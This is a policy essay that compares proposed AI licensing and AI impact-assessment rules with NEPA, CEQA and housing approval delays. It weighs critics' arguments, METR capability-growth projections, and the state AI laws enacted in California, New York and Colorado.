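Ball concedes that assessments make more sense for a bank that trains a system to judge loan applications. The bank's past decisions may reflect discrimination, the system has one known purpose, and the bank is already making a large investment, so a short pause matters little. One reader replied under the essay that the dentist would be irresponsible to change the business so much without understanding the system. Ball's example combines a pricing model with invoices, and the objection is fair for the pricing model but much less so for the invoices. The dentist also faces no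 hearing, lawsuit or wait for a permit. The burden is paperwork, which can discourage people from using AI but did not cause the eighteen-month delay to the tower at 469 Stevenson Street.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, added housing to the comparison. He wrote *From Paralysis to Progress* (2025) while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and he presented the debate as the abundance movement's first big test. He argues that homeowners dominate zoning hearings while the people who would live in the new homes are absent. He also argues that environmental impact statements use up time and money that could have gone into building, and that developers who can't predict the outcome of a process may build elsewhere or not at all.

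Frazier then applies this to New York's RAISE Act, which at that point would have required audits, to Colorado's reporting duties, and to a Vermont proposal for a new AI oversight body. He recommends a strong presumption that such requirements will together cause "procedure-induced paralysis", leading startups to give up on projects, move to other states or sell themselves to larger companies that can afford the compliance work. He prefers a federal framework that sets measurable goals and lets companies decide how to meet them.

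Frazier's point about absent beneficiaries carries over well to AI. A patient whom a future AI tool might help has no more reason to attend a hearing today than a future tenant does. But Frazier doesn't show that any of his three examples would include a hearing or let outsiders block a product, and he names no AI project that such rules have stopped. Ball complained that impact assessments put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build something. Frazier's "strong presumption" puts it on whoever proposes a rule instead.

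### What critics of licensing compare it to

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and the best-known supporter of e/acc, published two widely read essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that some executives who ask for AI regulation want a government-protected cartel that would keep out startups and open-source developers. He cited banking as a precedent, blaming the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis for making the biggest banks bigger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he named "vetocracy" as an enemy and claimed that slowing AI down would cost lives. He doesn't base his case on NEPA, CEQA or housing permits in either essay. YIMBY organizations don't seem to have made the comparison prominently either, although their work on housing gave Frazier much of his material.

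People arguing against government approval of AI models in 2026 more often brought up the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Some officials had wanted to copy that system. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute replied in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks can be measured, but people can use a language model in almost unlimited ways, so a certificate of safety would offer false comfort. He added that established companies can afford approval much more easily than startups.

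Lyons doesn't mention NEPA, but his argument suggests a stronger link to it than Ball's complaint about the word "impact" does. If no test can show that a model is safe, officials can always ask for another test, much as they can ask for more environmental study.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also used the FDA comparison, but its main concern was that officials would probably use their power over AI to punish companies they disliked. Thierer had made a similar argument with his example of the broadcasters. Supporters of government testing prefer a different comparison. Anthropic has proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

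### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the full case against licensing as a single argument from environmental review and housing. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Environmental review and discretionary housing approval cost more than they yield.
2. Their structure is the cause: vague standards, many veto points, challenges by outsiders, and officials who lose little by waiting.
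3. AI licensing would share that structure.
4. Delay costs more in software than in construction, because software can change every week.

The argument concludes that licensing AI would do more harm than good. Thierer comes closest to making the whole argument, but he applies it to mandatory audits. Ball and Frazier also criticize audits, assessments and reporting duties, so none of the three directly supports the premise that a license would share NEPA's structure. The evidence for the first two premises is mixed. The delays are real, but nobody has managed to measure the benefits, and their cause seems clearer for housing than for federal projects.

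Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because none of them concerns the benefits of licensing AI. We can learn little about the benefits of keeping a dangerous model off the market from the benefits of studying a highway's effects on its surroundings. Someone who thinks advanced AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon could accept every premise and still support licensing. Critics can answer, as Lyons does, that licensing would not prevent such a disaster, but that is a separate argument, and the history of NEPA does little to support it.

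### Divisions within the movements

Many people who want to speed up construction also want rules for AI. As a California state senator, Scott Wiener wrote laws that removed officials' discretion over approving many housing projects, and a 2025 bill whose CEQA reforms largely ended up in SB 131. He also wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a narrower one that Newsom signed in 2025. Neither AI bill included a licensing requirement. This makes his positions easier to reconcile, since he has opposed case-by-case discretion over new buildings and has not proposed it for new AI models.

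Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has also funded both causes. It has supported YIMBY groups for about a decade, announced a $120 million fund for abundance and economic growth in 2025, and is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. These grants show that a major backer of the abundance movement takes the risks of AI seriously, though not that it favors licensing. Ezra Klein, whom Frazier credits with popularizing abundance, shared this concern about AI in an April 2023 New York Times column that listed evaluations and audits among his priorities for regulation.

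Ball doesn't oppose all AI regulation either. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should regulate large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law would cover OpenAI but not a small dental practice.

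## Would AI licensing cause the same kind of delay?

The answer depends on which AI rule the critics have in mind. A license for the few companies that build the most capable models would work more like discretionary housing approval than like NEPA. A rule requiring every business that uses AI to write an impact assessment could apply as widely as NEPA does, but it wouldn't have to make anyone wait for permission.

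### The systems side by side

| | NEPA, CEQA and housing approval | License for frontier developers | Assessments by every business using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Federal involvement, or a local permit that leaves officials a choice | Training or releasing a model above some level of capability | Using AI in decisions about people, such as hiring or lending |
| Number covered | Tens of thousands of federal decisions a year, and most large housing projects in California | A few companies, at least at first | Potentially most employers, lenders and clinics |
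| Standard | Open-ended ("significant", "feasible") | Not yet written | Open-ended, but usually with no official decision to wait for |
| Who may sue | Neighbors, campaign groups and competitors | A developer, over a refusal; for outsiders it depends on the law | In Colorado, the state attorney general |
| If officials stay silent | The project usually waits | Depends on the law | The business goes ahead |
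| Where the harm falls | Mostly nearby | Possibly everywhere | On the people the decisions concern |

Congress has never passed a licensing law for general-purpose models, so the entries on licensing describe proposals. Some, including the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, would cover many more than a few developers.

Lawsuits are the largest unknown. A developer who was refused a license could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that NEPA plaintiffs use. Outsiders who wanted a court to cancel a license would have to show that it could harm them in particular. This would be harder for someone who fears that a model will help start a pandemic than it is for a building's neighbors, because a pandemic threatens everyone alike.

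Congress could also bring NEPA into AI licensing by accident, because issuing a federal license can trigger a NEPA review. *Calvert Cliffs*, the case that exposed agencies to strict review by judges, was a dispute over licensing. Unless Congress exempted AI licenses, the agency would have to handle them under NEPA, probably with a categorical exclusion that opponents could challenge.

The public usually has a smaller role in licensing than in housing approval. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford analysis by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues of whether AI licensing is feasible, notes that few licensing systems invite public comments or hold hearings, though nuclear reactor licensing does. An AI license of the usual kind could therefore be blocked at fewer points than a permit for an apartment building in San Francisco.

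Lawmakers can also decide what happens if officials do nothing. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans with the FDA, unless the agency objects. An AI law could work the same way.

### A license for frontier developers

Supporters of licensing can object that NEPA is the wrong comparison, because it applies to the government's own decisions and cannot forbid a harmful project. A licensing agency, by contrast, could decide whether a model was too dangerous.

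Critics may answer that this makes licensing worse, since the developer would face a possible refusal as well as a wait. Housing supports the critics on this point. San Francisco's supervisors used their vote on the Stevenson Street tower to ask for more study. An AI regulator would have a reason to do the same. The public would blame it for a disaster caused by a model it had approved, but few people would notice the benefits they lost when it held a model back.

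Supporters also argue that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Critics reply that courts widened the scope of both NEPA and CEQA. A numerical threshold, such as one based on the computing power used in training, would leave judges less to interpret, but it could still come to cover more models without any court ruling. Guha and colleagues expect the number of models meeting the criteria to grow, because the knowledge and tools for building them are widely available. They also warn that small models keep catching up with large ones, so the threshold would miss some models that regulators care about. Officials would then have a good reason to lower it.

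Regulating large companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would protect small users from this kind of growth, but it could miss a newcomer. OpenAI, for example, was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

A third objection is that the harms of AI could be less local than those of housing. Neighbors put up with a new building's noise and shade, and they elect the officials who decide whether to allow it, while many of its future tenants live elsewhere. A dangerous AI model might harm people everywhere, and a national regulator would answer both to those at risk and to those who stood to gain from the model. AI licensing would therefore avoid much of the local bias that works against building.

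But some groups would still care far more than the general public, especially companies that already held licenses. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), written by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on the agency's experience with more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. It concludes that these licenses came to protect the businesses holding them more than the public. If AI licensing went the same way, large companies would get through review while newcomers waited or gave up, which would be a serious failure but a different one from NEPA's.

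The author prefers standards that apply to everyone who offers AI, enforced by a new agency. This would avoid favoring license holders, but it would regulate many more companies than a frontier license would.

The lack of a safety standard is a bigger problem for licensing. The FDA already licenses AI in medicine, and by October 2022 it had approved more than 500 medical devices that use it, so licensing does not always halt a field. But officials can test those devices for their known purposes, much as crash tests imitate common road accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use, and Guha and colleagues think it would be exceptionally hard to set an approval standard without knowing how people will use the model. They also ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Without answers, officials would have to judge models case by case, as San Francisco judges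 buildings.

Mark and Scher (2025) defend licensing in *Governing AI R&D* and expect courts to treat AI development or its output as protected speech. In that case, a licensing system would generally need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. These safeguards would help AI licensing avoid much of what slows NEPA reviews and housing approval. They would also partly answer Ball's complaint that assessments presume guilt.

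However, Mark and Scher also want developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which is hard to reconcile with putting the burden on the government. A court can insist on a clear safety standard, but that doesn't help if nobody knows how to write one.

The agency would have slow procedures of its own. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public normally gets another 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take up to 90 more days to review the final version. They estimate that getting clearance to collect information from companies takes up to 208 days, or 268 with the last review they list. New safety tests could require the agency to repeat the process.

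They urge Congress to exempt AI regulators from these steps. That would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would take away the public's main chance to catch a bad rule before it took effect.

### Assessments by every business that uses AI

Ball's dentist faced this sort of rule, which resembles NEPA more closely. Many people would have to answer open-ended questions before trying something new, often for small and harmless projects. The amount of work depends on how the assessment is designed. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes several designs. One follows NEPA and could run to hundreds of pages, with public comment. Another follows European data protection law, which requires a similarly broad study but doesn't make companies publish it. In a third, Canada's government agencies answer about 60 mostly multiple-choice questions, and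 the score puts the system into one of four risk levels. Thierer's prediction that assessments would halt innovation is far more plausible for the NEPA design than for the Canadian one.

Selbst, a law professor, worries about nearly the opposite outcome, that AI assessments could become a formality. Companies would carry them out themselves, and he expects many to treat them as a way to limit costs and legal risk. He draws on research into American employment law, which found that firms set up diversity offices and training programs that often did little about discrimination, and that judges accepted these as evidence of compliance. He still supports the assessments, partly because lawmakers would learn from even imperfect records how companies build AI systems.

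The threat of lawsuits made NEPA documents longer. Selbst fears that company assessments will be empty because outsiders have so little power over them. Letting outsiders sue would make the assessments harder to fake, but it would also create the veto points that Thierer warns about. Lawmakers can adjust how much power outsiders have, but they probably can't avoid this tradeoff.

Selbst takes one useful idea from NEPA. Builders have a reason to reduce harm early because doing so may let them complete a shorter assessment. An AI law could likewise excuse companies from a full assessment if they used methods that regulators had already accepted.

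Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, also treat the impact statement as a model, though a flawed one. They value the duty to answer public comments, which made agencies' decisions more open. But they think the statements often justified a project's effects instead of holding anyone responsible for them. The comments also became hard to manage: a 1977 statement covered them in 15 pages, while one from 2020 reported about 59,000 comments. Mehta et al. suspect that Canada's questionnaire may be little more than a rubber stamp.

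One proposed solution is for developers to keep a record of their goals for an AI system, its measured performance and every change to it, and to continue updating that record after release. This answers Thierer's point that an audit can be out of date before it is finished. It avoids repeated delays only if developers can change the system without waiting for approval each time.

### What a delay means when AI improves this fast

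Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organization METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If the pace held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a review lasting t months:

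| Length of review | A comparable period | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Early government access under the June 2026 order | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 12 months | NEPA's deadline for an assessment | 10-fold | 270 hours |
| 18 months | The Board's delay at 469 Stevenson Street | 32-fold | 860 hours |
| 24 months | NEPA's deadline for an impact statement | 100-fold | 2,700 hours |

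A person working full time would need more than a year to put in 2,700 hours.

These figures are rough. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 131 days, which would give sevenfold growth in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that other ways of handling the data changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so a year's growth would be between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were less certain than the doubling time.

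Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's trend with companies' data on their own AI use, and finds that the projected horizon is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its real work. If Naam is right, both the loss from waiting and the danger of not waiting are smaller than they appear in the table.

The harm from waiting depends on what the license covers. If an agency took a month to review each release, the public would always be a month behind. The newest models would have horizons about 1.2 times as long as those of the models the public could use, but the gap wouldn't widen unless applications piled up. With a two-year review, the newest horizons would be 100 times as long, and users in other countries might already have the latest models. Requiring a license to train models could do even more harm, because a developer that couldn't start its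 next model during a review would fall further behind with each one.

The same growth makes it riskier to release models without review. A model released a year after the last careful test could handle tasks ten times as long, so the old results would be a poor guide to whether it could carry out a complete cyberattack, for example. If the developer had also published the model's weights, the files that let others run it, nobody could recall it.

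The calculation therefore favors quick reviews, if they can find the dangers. The FDA's record gives some reason to doubt that they can. Guha and colleagues report that its median review time for drugs was 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992 and had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications by 2018, but that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building up the government's ability to test models now and avoiding heavy rules until they are clearly necessary. Building that ability early would help speed up reviews, since a government can't quickly assemble expert testers after a danger has appeared.

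### What the enacted laws have done so far

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 is not a licensing law, because developers don't need the state's approval before releasing a model.

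New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee them. It doesn't require them to wait for officials to approve a model.

Colorado's AI Act came closest of the three to what Ball and Frazier feared. The 2024 law would have made many businesses write impact assessments for AI used in important decisions about people, but it never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the legislature repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026.

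The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Businesses must tell people when AI will play a real part in a decision about matters such as jobs, housing or health care (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the AI's role and let the person ask to correct wrong data. For banks, this includes showing customers the data that AI used to deny them a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

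The new law has no exemption for small businesses, so Ball was right to worry about its reach. But it excludes clerical uses, which should include the dentist's invoices. It would cover the pricing model only if the new prices could seriously limit a patient's access to care. Even then, the dentist would mainly have to give notices and explanations, and wouldn't need an official's approval before using the system.

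Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado will finish its detailed rules only shortly before they apply and has not estimated what they will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to prepare. Its complaint about uncertainty is reasonable, though it has an obvious interest in a later date. So far, Colorado has mostly delayed its own regulation. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the state was not enforcing the law in October, following a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier version.

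These laws are a weak test of the critics' predictions because two of the three have not taken effect and none requires a license. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months without an obvious slowdown in new models, which counts against the idea that any AI rule will paralyze AI development. But nobody seems to have measured its effect, and a count of new models would miss products that smaller companies decided not to build.

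The clearest delays of 2026 came from federal interventions over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In both cases, no licensing law gave officials a safety standard to apply or a deadline to meet.
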